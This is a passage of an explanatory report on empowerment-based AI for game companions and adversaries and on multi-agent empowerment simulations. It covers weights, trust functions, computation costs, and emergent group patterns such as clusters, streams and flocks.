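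They instead changed the model of what actions do, a repair they call health-performance consistency. Let γ be a character's current health divided by its maximum health. Each action has its normal effect with probability γ, and otherwise the character does nothing:

p′(s|a) = γ · p(s|a) + (1 − γ) · [1 if s is the result of idling, 0 otherwise]

Every wound now makes the character's actions less reliable, which reduces its empowerment. For example, a character on open floor that can stay still or step in four directions has 2.32 bits of one-step empowerment at full health, 1.92 with nine of its ten health points left, and 1.00 with five. In a repeat of the first scene, the companion protected the player from wounds as well as death.

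Over a short lookahead, empowerment reflects harm only if the harm immediately takes away options, so the designers had to add the assumption that health matters. If wounded characters in the game perform as well as healthy ones, this assumption makes the companion's predictions less accurate, even though its behaviour improves. Guckelsberger and colleagues regard this repair as a shortcut that a long enough lookahead would make unnecessary.

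### Following the player through a corridor

In the second scene, the player walked from one room to another through a narrow corridor. If only movement is counted, two-step empowerment falls from 3.70 bits on open floor to 2.32 bits in a corridor one cell wide, so a companion that maximised only its own empowerment would go to the middle of its room and stay there.

Transfer empowerment made the companion go through the corridor, because it was high only where the companion could directly influence the player. With the other weights at their usual values, this worked only if the transfer weight was at least 0.3, which was the value chosen. A bottleneck that put the companion at a greater disadvantage might need a higher weight.

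Salge and Polani accept that this term keeps the companion close, but they prefer transfer empowerment in the opposite direction, from the human's actions to the robot's sensor. One reason is that control over a shared part of the environment is limited, as with the lamp that has two switches. A companion that maximises its influence over what the player perceives therefore has an incentive to take control away from the player. In their simulation, a robot shut down whenever the human came within a fixed distance. The human's influence over the robot began to rise at the distance where the robot's own empowerment began to fall.

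Their other reason is that a robot can increase the human's influence by reacting reliably. In another simulation, the robot copied the human's movements whenever it could see them, so the human strongly influenced where it went. If the measure ran from robot to human, increasing it in the same way would require the human to react more reliably to the robot.

### Helping without getting in the way

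The third scene tested whether the companion could stay close without blocking the player. As on the small grid with two agents, characters that stand close together limit each other's options. Both can gain by moving apart on open floor, but they compete where space is short. A companion in a doorway can enter either room but stops the player from getting past. Guckelsberger and colleagues found that combining the player's empowerment with the companion's own would make the characters repel each other.

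A simplified calculation shows how the third term changes this. Suppose the floor is open, the characters can only step or idle, and each can see two cells in every direction, including diagonally. One character stands still while the other takes two steps. If the companion moves out of the player's sight, the player cannot tell where it went, so all such moves count as one outcome. The table gives the values in bits, using the weights from the dungeon tests.

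| Companion's position | Player's empowerment | Companion's empowerment | Transfer empowerment | Weighted sum without transfer | Full weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly beside the player | 3.46 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 2.42 | 3.46 |
| Diagonally next to the player | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.46 | 2.51 | 3.55 |
| Six cells away | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0 | 2.59 | 2.59 |

Adding transfer empowerment changes the best of the three positions from the one six cells away to the diagonal cell, where the companion is in view but not directly in the player's path. The companion in the dungeon game also stayed at the corners around the player whenever it could, and either went ahead or followed.

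The companion also avoided standing where the player could shoot it. Salge told Quanta Magazine that it was "very afraid of you", because it modeled the player as acting at random, which in effect made the player a psychopath. The player would rarely want to shoot the companion, but the calculation gave that action the same probability as any other. The option to shoot also puts the two agents' empowerment in conflict. It can increase the player's empowerment, since the player would see the result, but it lowers the empowerment the companion can expect for itself.

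To repair this, the researchers added a trust function. It removes a player action from the companion's predictions if the companion has some empowerment before the player acts and the action has more than a threshold probability τ of reducing that empowerment to zero. Actions with only a small risk of killing the companion stay in, because they might benefit the player a great deal. The function compares the companion's empowerment just before and just after the player's action, so it does not attribute the effects of an enemy's attack to the player. With the trust function, staying within the player's range scored higher, so the companion had less reason to flee.

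Guckelsberger and colleagues say that health-performance consistency is optional, but that some coordination between the companion's predictions and the player's likely behaviour is necessary for support to emerge. A good companion therefore needs both a positive weight on the player's empowerment and an assumption that the player is friendly. That assumption could be wrong, and the trust function would leave the companion exposed to a player who wanted to kill it.

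The trust function is also crude because it applies only if a single player action could reduce the companion's empowerment to zero, so the model still assumes that the player is as likely as not to wound or obstruct the companion. Guckelsberger and colleagues proposed making each player action more or less likely in the model according to how much it helps or harms the two characters. They also suggested learning from observation what players actually do. With either change, the trust function would still affect only the average in the final score, and the empowerment calculations would still allow for the player being hostile.

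### When both are in danger

In the last scene, one enemy threatened the companion while another threatened the player. When the player had enough health to survive a hit, the companion first escaped its own attacker and let the player be wounded. It then killed the player's attacker before it could kill the player, and finally killed the enemy chasing the companion. When the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player.

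The weights explain both results. Suppose all three quantities are 3 bits while both characters are alive and healthy. If the player dies, the player's empowerment and the transfer empowerment fall to zero, which leaves a total of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If the companion dies instead, its own empowerment and the transfer empowerment fall to zero, which leaves 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the companion sacrifices itself. But if escaping only wounds the player, reducing the player's empowerment to 2 bits, the total is 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.5, and escaping is better than sacrifice.

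Guckelsberger and colleagues were not sure that the same weights would suit other games. They suggested tuning the weights through automated play, or replacing them with a strict order in which the companion first maximises the player's empowerment and considers the other terms only to break ties. Salge and Polani object that the human's empowerment almost always differs slightly between actions, so the other terms would hardly ever count. A strict order would also prevent the companion from accepting a minor wound to the player in order to survive, even though the player may want it to.

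Salge and Polani conjecture that the weights might be unnecessary if the companion could calculate the human's empowerment far enough ahead. A companion that dies or wanders off cannot help the human later, so maximizing the human's empowerment alone might lead it to protect itself and stay close. No one has tested this in the dungeon game, where even a lookahead of eleven would take a lot of computation.

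## How does the same formula produce an adversary?

A designer turns the companion into an adversary by making the weight on the player's empowerment negative. The character then looks for actions that leave the player with few options and itself with many. Guckelsberger and colleagues called this rule coupled empowerment minimisation and tested it in their 2018 paper *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*. Their adversary hunted, blocked and trapped the player without being scripted to, and in one case it healed a dying player to keep control over that player. A later, much larger test found that the negative weight lowers a player's score, but that the positive weight brings no matching benefit.

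### One changed sign

This version of the dungeon game has only two characters, who take turns. The adversary maximises the same weighted sum as the companion, except that the player's weight α_P is negative. By default, the adversary's own empowerment E_A has weight α_A = 0.5, the player's empowerment has weight α_P = −0.5, and transfer has weight 0.1, with a lookahead of 3. Both characters start with two health points, can only step or idle, and sense other characters within three cells. The researchers then added abilities such as shooting or pushing. They also kept health-performance consistency, the rule that makes a wounded character's actions less reliable, so that wounds as well as death lower empowerment.

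The transfer weight stays positive because an adversary, like a companion, has to be somewhere it can affect the player.

Telling the adversary to minimise the player's health or score instead would tie it to one quantity in one game, and would tend to produce a character that only tries to win. Guckelsberger and colleagues distinguish opponents that play to win, as in chess, from villains that exist to give the player an interesting challenge, and they wanted a rule that could drive either.

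With the default weights, the terms for the adversary's own empowerment and the player's empowerment add up to half the difference between the two. If two identical characters meet on open floor, each restricts the other equally, so the difference is zero wherever the adversary stands. Only the transfer term then draws the adversary towards the player. Walls, weapons and injuries break this symmetry, which the adversary can exploit.

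### Opportunists and daredevils

Suppose the player is standing in a corner, under the simplified rules of the companion's two-step calculation. The table gives the three quantities in bits, then the total for the default weights and for a more aggressive set (0.1 for the adversary's own empowerment, −1.0 for the player's and 0.1 for transfer).

| Adversary's position | Player's empowerment | Own empowerment | Transfer empowerment | Default total | Aggressive total |
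|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far away on open floor | 2.58 | 3.70 | 0 | 0.56 | −2.21 |
| Two cells out along the diagonal | 2.58 | 3.70 | 2.81 | 0.84 | −1.93 |
| Diagonally next to the player | 2.32 | 3.32 | 3.17 | 0.82 | −1.67 |
| On one of the corner's two exits | 2.00 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 0.68 | −1.44 |

With the default weights, the adversary does best two cells out, where it stays in view and keeps all its own options. With the aggressive weights, it does best on the exit. Standing there lowers its own empowerment by 0.89 bits, which hardly matters under these weights, and lowers the player's by 0.58 bits.

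The first experiment showed a similar split. A wall with a small gap at each end separated the adversary, in the upper half of an arena, from the player in the lower half. The gaps were bottlenecks where a character had few options. An adversary with a ranged attack and the default weights stayed in its own half but killed the player with two shots if the player came in. Guckelsberger and colleagues call this type an opportunist.

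They then changed the player's weight to −1.0 and cut the adversary's own weight to 0.1, which turned the adversary into a "daredevil" that chased and shot the player. (A caption in the paper gives the daredevil's own weight as zero. The order of the positions in the table is the same either way.)

When the player could also shoot, the adversary dodged and kept its distance. The assumption that the player acts at random made the companion flee from its own ally, but it suits a character whose opponent is armed.

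### Lava and a single recharge tile

In the second experiment, both characters started on a platform surrounded by lava. Each had four health points and lost one for every turn in the lava. When the adversary could only step or idle, it walked up to the player and blocked its way. When it could also push, it shoved the player into the lava and then blocked every path back to the platform.

The formula has no term for lava or pushing. The adversary found the tactic of pushing the player into lava because its model of the game predicted that the player would lose health there, that injury would make the player's actions less reliable, and that few sequences of actions would bring the player back alive.

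Next, the researchers let the adversary fly and shoot, while the player could only walk and hit adjacent characters. Flying characters take no damage from lava. The adversary escaped over the lava when the player attacked, then returned to shoot from a distance once the player turned away.

In another scenario, both characters could push and hit, and the platform had a recharge tile that restored health to whoever stood on it. The characters fought at close range until the adversary's health was almost gone. The adversary then moved onto the tile to recover, pushing the player off if necessary.

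On open floor, a character that can step or idle has more empowerment the healthier it is: 2.32 bits of one-step empowerment with all four health points, 1.53 with three, 1.00 with two and 0.50 with one. Recovering from one point to two therefore adds half a bit. With the default weights, gaining that half bit raises the adversary's total by 0.25, and keeping an equally wounded player from gaining it avoids a loss of another 0.25. A character that maximised only its own empowerment would have just the first reason to fight for the tile.

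Losing the first point reduces empowerment the most, so these figures do not explain why the adversary waited so long. A more likely reason is that death affects the calculation only when it can happen within the three-step lookahead. An adversary with one point left could lose all its empowerment at the next hit.

### Why the adversary keeps its victim alive

When the researchers let the adversary heal the player by one health point per turn, it still pushed the player into the lava, but began healing once the player was close to death. The lava took one point per turn and the healing restored one, so the player stayed alive with too little health to reach the platform.

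The formula explains this. If the adversary lets the player die, the player's empowerment and the transfer empowerment both fall to zero, and only the adversary's own empowerment counts. If it heals the player, all three terms remain. Healing therefore gives the higher total when

α_A · (E_A with the player alive − E_A with the player dead) + α_T · E_T > |α_P| · E_P

The left side is the adversary's gain from having a living victim, and the right side is the penalty for leaving that victim some control. The penalty is small because a trapped player with one health point can do little to change what happens to it. The gain can be larger because the adversary senses where the player is, so pushing the player, healing it or letting it die can each lead to a different sensor reading. A living victim increases the adversary's empowerment just as a pushable box increases the empowerment of an agent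 beside it.

To illustrate the balance with invented numbers, suppose the adversary has 3.5 bits of empowerment while the player is alive and 3.0 bits once the player is dead. The trapped player has 0.4 bits, and transfer empowerment is 1.0 bit.

| Weight on the adversary's own empowerment | Total if it heals the player | Total if it lets the player die | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 1.65 | 1.50 | Heal |
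| 0.1 | 0.35 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.25 | 0.30 | Let die |

In this example, the adversary's choice changes when the weight on its own empowerment falls below 0.2. Guckelsberger and colleagues saw the same reversal in their game. When they reduced this weight, the adversary let the player die. An adversary that gives less weight to its own empowerment is therefore more reckless, like the daredevil, and more likely to kill a victim it could have kept alive.

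Equal and opposite weights do not make the contest zero-sum. When the player dies in the example, the player loses 0.4 bits of empowerment and the adversary loses 0.5, so their total falls from 3.9 bits to 3.0. The game's rules, rather than the weights the adversary places on each character's empowerment, determine whether one character's loss is the other's gain. The adversary has every reason to take away the player's options when doing so doesn't reduce its own empowerment, but once the player is nearly dead, both characters would lose empowerment if the player died.

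If the player also maximised its own empowerment minus the adversary's, and neither counted transfer empowerment, the two characters' scores would be exactly opposed. Their total empowerment could still rise or fall.

### Attacking from a distance

The third experiment tested whether the adversary could harm a distant player. The player started in a corridor covered by three turrets, each of which shot arrows when someone stood on its trigger tile. The triggers were in front of the adversary, on the far side of a wall with two passages. Both characters also had a ranged attack.

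The adversary could not sense what the arrows did, so its own empowerment gave it no way to choose between the triggers. It could choose using the other two terms, transfer empowerment and the player's empowerment. The player's sensor included its own health, so the adversary could influence what the player perceived by using a turret that could hit the player. Transfer empowerment was therefore highest on and around the trigger for whichever turret had the player in range. A hit also lowered the player's health, which reduced the player's empowerment.

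The adversary triggered the right turrets as the player walked towards the goal. While the player was between turrets, the adversary waited between the triggers, where it could strike soonest. When the player neared the open passage, it left the triggers and attacked directly, at the risk of being shot. In a variant where the adversary had only one of its two health points, it stayed where it was and shot.

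### A test with 39,240 games

The 2018 experiments show what the formula can do in scenes the researchers picked. The researchers concentrated on the combinations of abilities and surroundings that changed the adversary's behaviour most. They described what it did but did not measure how often it succeeded. They planned a quantitative study with software players, partly to remove their own influence on the results.

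*A quantitative study of interactions*, a master's thesis advised by Guckelsberger at Aalto University in Finland, took up this task. A program played a test game 39,240 times alongside three CEM agents with different weights, on 120 maps and with varying rules. The program chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, a general method that tries out many possible continuations of a game and favours moves that have led to good results. The thesis recorded the final scores and the course of each game.

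When the CEM agent's weights were meant to make it antagonistic, the player scored fewer points than alongside a character that acted at random. The weights meant to make the agent supportive did not produce supportive behaviour. The weights still affected how often both the player and the CEM agent chose their various actions.

This is better evidence for the adversary than the hand-picked scenes, because the maps and rules varied and the player pursued its own goal. But a character that acts at random is a weak baseline. The comparison does not show whether a CEM adversary is more effective, or more interesting to play against, than an ordinary scripted enemy.

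The result is worse for the companion. This may be because hindering someone is easier than helping. An adversary that removes many of a player's options will probably remove some that the player needs to score. A companion, however, can add many options that don't help the player score, even in a game where progress brings more options.

### What one decision costs

In the 2018 study, the researchers calculated every empowerment value exhaustively to see small effects. The computation required grows exponentially with the lookahead.

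Suppose each character has six actions: four steps, idling and shooting. The adversary considers each of its six actions and the player's six possible replies to each. It needs the player's empowerment in the six states that follow its own action, and both its own empowerment and the transfer empowerment in the 36 states that follow the player's reply. From each of these 42 states, it has to look ahead three turns for each character. Six turns with six actions each give 6⁶, or 46,656, sequences. A single decision therefore involves 42 × 46,656 sequences, or about 1.96 million.

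Each additional step of lookahead multiplies this number by 36. A lookahead of 2 requires about 54,000 sequences, a lookahead of 4 about 70.5 million, and a lookahead of 5 about 2.5 billion. A third character with six actions that the adversary could not predict would raise the factor per step to 216.

A program can save work by merging sequences that lead to the same state. But health-performance consistency adds branches, because every action by a wounded character can work or fail. After exploring the sequences, the program still has to calculate 78 channel capacities, each over 216 three-action sequences.

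Empowerment takes a lot of computation even for a single agent. In the block world of *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, an agent with 12 actions needed 22,621 calls to the game model to choose its next move by exhaustive four-step search. A ten-step exhaustive search would have to cover almost 62 billion action sequences. The paper's faster search spends more of its time on first moves that have already led to new states.

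In one test, the agent stood on a small platform surrounded by lava, with a narrow bridge leading to a much larger area. Using up to 10,000 model calls, the best version of the search stepped towards the bridge 52% of the time, compared with 2% for random sampling. However, the method assumes that every action has exactly one outcome. It would need to be adapted for a CEM agent, which faces an unpredictable player and, with health-performance consistency, unreliable actions.

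Guckelsberger and colleagues saw more promise in neural networks that estimate mutual information. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022) used such an estimate for their version of transfer empowerment in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*. In each pair of agents they trained, a speaker knew which landmark was the target and had to guide a listener there with a limited set of symbols. Adding transfer empowerment to the shared reward improved performance in three such tasks. Unlike the dungeon characters, these agents needed training. All the tasks were also cooperative, so the study does not show whether the approach would work for an adversary.

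Approximation also poses a particular risk for CEM because the best actions can have very similar totals. In the corner example, the default totals for the two best positions differ by only about 0.02, so a small error in any of the three estimates could make the adversary choose the second-best position.

### Weights and the random player

Small changes to the weights can also change the adversary's behaviour. In the corner example, with the other two weights at their defaults, the adversary stands two cells out until the player's weight drops below about −0.58. It then moves to the cell diagonally next to the player, and at about −0.91 it steps onto the exit.

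Guckelsberger and colleagues see this sensitivity as an advantage, because a designer can create a cautious guard or a reckless hunter by changing a few numbers. But they chose the weights for each type by hand and tried only a few combinations.

The effect of the weights also depends on the rest of the game. Each weight sets how many bits of one quantity the adversary will give up for a bit of another, and how much each quantity can change depends on the characters' abilities, their sensors and the lookahead. If a designer gives the adversary wings, its own empowerment may vary much more from place to place than the player's does, and the same weights may then produce a different personality. This sensitivity to the rules lets the adversary adapt to new abilities without any change to its code, but a designer who wants the guard to stay cautious may have to adjust the weights whenever the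 rules change.

The assumption that the player acts at random causes a different problem. Suppose the player stands at the edge of the platform and can idle or step in four directions. The adversary assumes a one-in-five chance that the player will walk into the lava on its next turn. When the flying adversary escaped over the lava, it assumed the player was just as likely to follow as to stay on the platform. A human player would rarely walk into the lava in either case, so the adversary expects unlikely mistakes and may fail to prepare for sensible replies.

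Assuming that the player wants to minimise the adversary's empowerment would not solve this, because many players would rather avoid an enemy than fight it. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest modelling the player as maximising their own empowerment, which should be a reasonable guess in games where progress brings more options. The adversary could also save computation by ignoring replies that such a player would be unlikely to choose. They expect inferring the player's actual goals to work even better.

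They also propose using deliberate errors to adjust the difficulty. An adversary that underestimates the player would be overconfident, and one that expects every player to attack would be nervous. Nobody has yet shown that players would notice or enjoy these differences.

### Tests with people

Both the companion paper and the adversary paper end with plans to study human players, but no such test of a CEM character seems to have followed. *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames*, Guckelsberger's 2020 doctoral thesis, describes both studies as qualitative and observational. The thesis does use comments that people made while playing a game, but for a different model, which uses players' empowerment to predict how they will experience a game. More work may follow, as Guckelsberger's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a €540,000 grant for research on social intrinsic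 motivation from 2025 to 2029.

Research on other companions suggests that players do not always want more help. In *What Can I Do for You* (2026), 24 people played a virtual-reality puzzle game with an AI companion whose four modes differed in how much it helped and how players interacted with it. Fully automated help gave players the least work but made the game less enjoyable overall. The companion did not use empowerment, so the study does not test CEM.

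The closest evidence for adversaries comes from *Predicting Player Experience without the Player* (2017), in which Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues explored the link between empowerment and experience. They identified the sense that one's actions have an effect as the experience most likely to follow empowerment, with indirect effects on challenge and involvement. If this is right, an adversary that minimises the player's empowerment may make a game feel unresponsive as well as difficult. The healing adversary is an extreme case because it holds the player in the lava, unable to recover or lose.

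## What happens when every agent maximises its own control at once?

When every agent in a group maximises its own empowerment, the group tends to form patterns that nobody designed. In simulations, such agents have packed into clusters, split into opposing streams or stayed together as a single flock, and strong agents have limited the control of weak ones. The outcome depends on what the agents perceive, how strongly their actions affect each other and how evenly matched they are. The agents often end up with less control than they could have had by coordinating.

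### When company is worth having

In 2007, Capdepuy and colleagues studied when two agents gain control by being together. They placed the agents on an eight-by-eight grid whose opposite edges join, so an agent that leaves on one side comes back on the other. The agents had rigid bodies, most of them L-shaped, and a move failed if it would make the bodies overlap. The researchers varied body size and how much each agent knew about the other's position, from nothing to all six bits.

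Agents gained empowerment only if they could collide and knew something about each other's position. Once they could collide, more shared information meant more empowerment. Larger bodies also increased empowerment, until the agents became so large that they could hardly move.

This differs from the small grid at the start of this report, where a stationary neighbour only took options away, because the agents in the 2007 experiment did not know where they were when they chose an action. On an empty grid without edges, an agent that starts from an unknown cell could end up anywhere whether it steps east or west, so its new position carries no information about its action. A second agent serves as a landmark. An agent that tries to step east is more likely to end up just west of the other agent, which blocks its way, so a sensor that reports both positions carries a little information about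 the action. The effect was tiny, with empowerment below 0.02 bits in every case.

Capdepuy later varied what an agent in a ring of six cells knew before it acted. An agent with full information had the most empowerment when the other agent constrained it least. The presence of another agent therefore helps agents that do not know where they are or can see only part of their surroundings. An agent whose sensor detects only other agents needs another agent present to have any empowerment, because alone it perceives the same thing whatever it does.

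The 2007 study also tested crowds of up to about a hundred agents on a larger grid. The agents moved at random and sensed only how many others were nearby. Empowerment was lowest when the grid was almost empty or almost full. It was highest in between, where agents had room to move and enough neighbours that moving changed the number they sensed.

### Why structure raises empowerment

Capdepuy searched for the arrangement of 50 agents on a ten-by-ten grid that would give them the most empowerment. When the agents' sensors detected neighbours separately to the north, south, east and west, the best arrangement was a checkerboard.

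An agent that stays still on the checkerboard detects nobody. If it steps west, it detects agents to the north, south and west, but none to the east, because it has just left that cell. Each of the other three steps leaves a different side empty. The five actions produce five different readings, which gives 2.32 bits, as on open floor. Every agent has the same surroundings, so an action has the same result wherever an agent takes it. In a random crowd, a step west could lead to almost any reading, so it would be hard to infer the step from the reading.

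Structure thus raises empowerment by making the results of actions predictable, provided it leaves free cells to move into. The 2.32 bits assume that one agent moves while the others stay put, and the checkerboard would break up if they all moved at once.

To see whether selfish agents would create such structures themselves, Capdepuy and colleagues put 1,000 agents on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Each agent sensed only the number of agents in the seven-by-seven square around it. A program recorded how actions changed these readings and calculated the empowerment of each reading. Agents then moved towards the readings with the highest empowerment. After every million moves, the program recalculated the empowerment values, because the agents' new behaviour had changed their surroundings.

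The agents formed dense clusters (some ringed by other agents), regions of different density, and pulsing patterns. In some runs, empowerment rose sharply as a structure formed, probably because the structure reinforced the behaviour that had created it. None of these structures lasted. The agents eventually adopted a new rule of behaviour, which led to different structures.

Capdepuy repeated the experiment with a sensor that also registered on which sides the crowd was denser, and compared three kinds of behaviour.

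| Behaviour of the 1,000 agents | Average empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.40 |
| Each agent maximises its own empowerment | 0.53 to 0.60 |
| All follow one rule chosen to maximise the group's empowerment | 1.38 |

The rule chosen for the group arranged the agents in one continuous line that formed evenly spaced stripes. Selfish agents did only slightly better than random ones. Capdepuy's explanation is that an agent moving to a better position can hem in its neighbours. Each agent does best with others nearby and some room to move, but as more agents push into a cluster, those inside get stuck.

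Selfishness may not explain the whole gap. The selfish agents looked only one move ahead and used statistics from the previous round, while the search for a group rule tested complete rules by their long-run results. Selfish agents with more foresight might have avoided some of the crowding.

### Treating the others as noise

Counting outcomes works for agents that step from cell to cell, but not for bodies that move continuously. Shah and colleagues developed a method for such systems in 2026. They treat the group as an interference channel, in which each agent sends a signal to its own sensor and the other agents' actions disturb it. At each moment, the method works as follows:

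1. It predicts how the system would move over the lookahead if no agent did anything.
2. It calculates how a small push by each agent would change what each agent later senses. This step is called linearisation, because it assumes that a push twice as large has twice the effect.
3. It gives each agent a power budget, which limits the average squared size of its pushes. Without a budget, an agent could drown out any noise and its empowerment would have no limit.
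4. It finds the mix of pushes that would carry the most information to each agent's own sensor, counting the other agents' pushes as noise.
5. It repeats step 4, since a change in one agent's mix changes the noise for the others, until no agent could do better by changing only its own mix.

The result is a Nash equilibrium, which gives each agent's empowerment in the current state. An agent with a selfish policy then acts to reach a state where its own empowerment is higher, while one with an altruistic policy does this for one named agent and gives its own empowerment no weight. Unlike the game companion, the altruist has no separate incentive to survive, stay close to the other agent or influence it.

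The equilibrium applies only to the hypothetical pushes that the method uses to measure empowerment. The agents' actual behaviour follows from a separate rule. Shah and colleagues do not show that this behaviour is also an equilibrium, so an agent might still gain by switching to another policy.

### A worked example

The simplest version of this model has two agents, A and B, that each set one number. A's sensor reads

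s = a + c · b + noise

where a is A's action, b is B's action and c is the coupling, which sets how strongly B's action affects A's sensor. Let the noise have a variance of 1, and let P and Q be the power budgets of A and B. From A's point of view, B's action adds c²Q to the noise. The standard formula for a channel with Gaussian noise then gives A's empowerment:

E = ½ log₂(1 + P / (1 + c²Q))

B's empowerment follows by swapping P and Q. The numbers below are an illustration, not results from an experiment.

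| Power of A and B | Coupling c | A's empowerment (bits) | B's empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 and 10 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 and 1 | 0 | 3.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 and 1 | 1 | 2.84 | 0.007 |

With equal powers of 10, full coupling reduces each agent's empowerment from 1.73 bits to 0.47. If the agents took turns, as with the shared lamp and its two switches, each would have 1.73 bits half the time, an average of 0.86. If an agent could also save its power while waiting and use 20 on its turn, its average would be 1.10 bits.

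However, each agent's empowerment rises with its own power whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to hold back alone, and both use their full budgets. When B goes from zero to full power, it gains 0.47 bits of empowerment and A loses 1.26. The conflict is not zero-sum, because the agents' total empowerment is higher when one of them uses no power.

If both agents raised their power budgets from 10 to 1,000, each would gain only 0.03 bits, because the interference grows along with the signal. Halving both budgets to 5 would not help either, and would leave each agent with 0.44 bits. Taking turns works because it separates the two signals.

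At these powers, if c is below about 0.42, the agents interfere so little that both do better by acting at the same time than by taking turns, even if they could save power between turns.

When the agents have powers of 100 and 1, full coupling reduces each agent's empowerment by 0.49 bits. This is about a seventh of the strong agent's empowerment and almost all of the weak agent's.

### How each agent divides its effort

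Most agents can influence more than one quantity, such as a position and a speed, and must decide how to divide their power between them. The best division follows a rule called water-filling, which gives more power to the quantities with less noise, just as water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor collects more where the floor is lower.

Suppose A has a power of 10, and the noise is 1 in the first quantity and 3 in the second. The water level is 7, so A puts 6 units into the first quantity and 4 into the second, which gives it 2.01 bits. If B then raises the noise in the first quantity to 5, A's best split becomes 4 and 6, and its empowerment falls to 1.22 bits. A's new split changes the noise that B faces, so B adjusts as well. Iterative water-filling repeats these adjustments until neither agent changes its allocation.

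Radio engineers use the same procedure when several transmitters share a set of frequencies. In their tutorial *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel* (Leshem and Zehavi, 2009), two users with equal power share two frequency bands. Each user can keep to its own band or spread its power over both by water-filling. With a power of 10, a noise of 1 and half of each user's power leaking into the other's signal, their formulas give these results:

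| | The other keeps to one band | The other spreads out |
|---|---|---|
| A user that keeps to one band gets | 1.73 bits | 1.22 bits |
| A user that spreads out gets | 1.79 bits | 1.28 bits |

Each user gains by spreading out, whatever the other does. But if both spread out, each gets 1.28 bits instead of the 1.73 they would get if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

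The strength of the interference determines which game the users are in. With the same power and noise, spreading out is best for both users if less than about 23% of the power leaks across, so there is no dilemma. Above about 55%, each user does better by doing the opposite of the other. Leshem and Zehavi compare this case to the game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way.

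For agents that seek empowerment, keeping to one band corresponds to specialising in one part of a shared environment. Iterative water-filling is a method for finding the outcome of competition, so the empowerment it calculates can be well below what the agents could achieve by specialising or taking turns.

The procedure may also fail to settle. Leshem and Zehavi describe three users who adjust simultaneously. They all move into the quieter of two bands, find it noisy, move together to the other band and then move back, without end. In another example, the only equilibrium is for each user to put two thirds of its power into one band and one third into the other, but the users never reach it, even if they adjust one at a time.

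*Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control* (Wang, 2025) gives conditions that rule out such cycles. If the users interfere weakly enough with each other, there is only one equilibrium, and the procedure reaches it from any starting point. Moving only part of the way towards the best response at each step can also prevent oscillation. Shah and colleagues rely on Wang's conditions but do not show that their simulated systems meet them. The conditions are most likely to fail when agents are strongly coupled, which is when rivalry matters most.

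Treating other agents as noise is a restrictive assumption. *Shannon Meets Nash on the Interference Channel* (Berry and Tse, 2010) points out that a receiver can sometimes do better by decoding the interference. When two users face identical conditions and can choose more freely how to send and decode their signals, an efficient and equal split is always one of the equilibria. In the worked example, very strong coupling (c² of at least 11) would do no harm, because each receiver could decode the other's signal, subtract it and recover the full 1.73 bits. The formula that treats the signal as noise gives less than 0.07 bits. An agent could do the same only if it knew enough about how the other agent chooses its actions.

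### Two pendulums on one tendon

Shah and colleagues first applied their method to a pair of pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent can twist only its own hinge, senses only its own angle, and looks 1.3 seconds ahead. The researchers varied each agent's maximum torque, or twisting force, and recorded which pendulums ended up within one radian (about 57 degrees) of upright.

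The agents stand up without being told to, because the upright position gives an agent more control over what it will sense, if it is strong enough to get there. An upright pendulum is unstable, so a small push can send it falling either way and makes a large difference to its later angle, whereas a hanging pendulum swings back after the same push.

When both agents were selfish and one was much stronger, the stronger one usually reached the upright position, stayed there, and held the weaker one down through the tendon. Its objective had no term for the other agent, so this was a side effect. An adversary with a negative weight on the player's empowerment would restrain its opponent on purpose, but the weaker pendulum is restrained in both cases.

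When the two agents had similar torque, both could reach the upright position together. Shah and colleagues call this cooperation, although neither agent was trying to help the other. Each generally had less empowerment than a strong agent that dominated a weak one, so an agent that could choose its partner would still prefer a much weaker partner. Neither agent stood up when the maximum torque was below about 0.5 in the simulation's units.

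The researchers then made the right-hand agent altruistic, so that it acted only to raise the left-hand agent's empowerment. The left agent reached the upright position with much less torque, even in cases where it would have failed if both agents had been selfish. The stronger the right agent was, the less torque the left agent needed. A strong neighbour can therefore hold an agent down or lift it up, depending on whose empowerment the neighbour maximises.

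### A flock that splits in two

The second test used 125 agents in a version of a standard flocking model that Tamás Vicsek and colleagues published in 1995. The agents move at constant speed, and each tends to turn towards the average heading of its neighbours. Shah and colleagues gave each agent some control over how it turns and a sensor that measures only its own heading.

Without that control, the flock soon moved in one direction, and average empowerment fell steadily as the agents aligned. An agent that tries to turn away from aligned neighbours gets pulled back, so its steering has little lasting effect.

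When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the agents started from random headings, formed thin strands, and then settled into two streams that flowed in opposite directions. Physicists measure alignment with an order parameter, which is 1 when all agents move in the same direction and 0 when their headings cancel out. It approached 1 in the ordinary flock and stayed near 0 in the selfish one. Average empowerment stayed much higher in the selfish flock.

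Agents might benefit from opposing traffic because an agent facing directly against its neighbours is at a balance point, like an upright pendulum. If it turns slightly to either side, the pull of its neighbours turns it further, so small actions have large effects on its heading. This explanation fits agents at the edge of a stream better than those in the middle, whose nearest neighbours move the same way they do.

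A variant with 100 agents gives it some support. One agent was a selfish leader, and the other 99 acted only to raise the leader's empowerment. The followers aligned with each other while the leader moved in the opposite direction. The leader's empowerment rose because the followers gave up their own freedom to change direction.

The calculation remains feasible for a group of this size because distant agents hardly affect each other, so a program could ignore most pairs. On average, agents less than 1.76 units apart influenced one another about 700 times as strongly as those between 1.76 and 3.52 units apart.

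### Why another flock stayed together

An earlier simulation gave the opposite result. In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion* (Charlesworth and Turner, 2019), agents that keep their options open formed a single cohesive flock with an order parameter of about 0.98. The researchers' university, Warwick, presented this as a clue to how cooperation emerges among animals.

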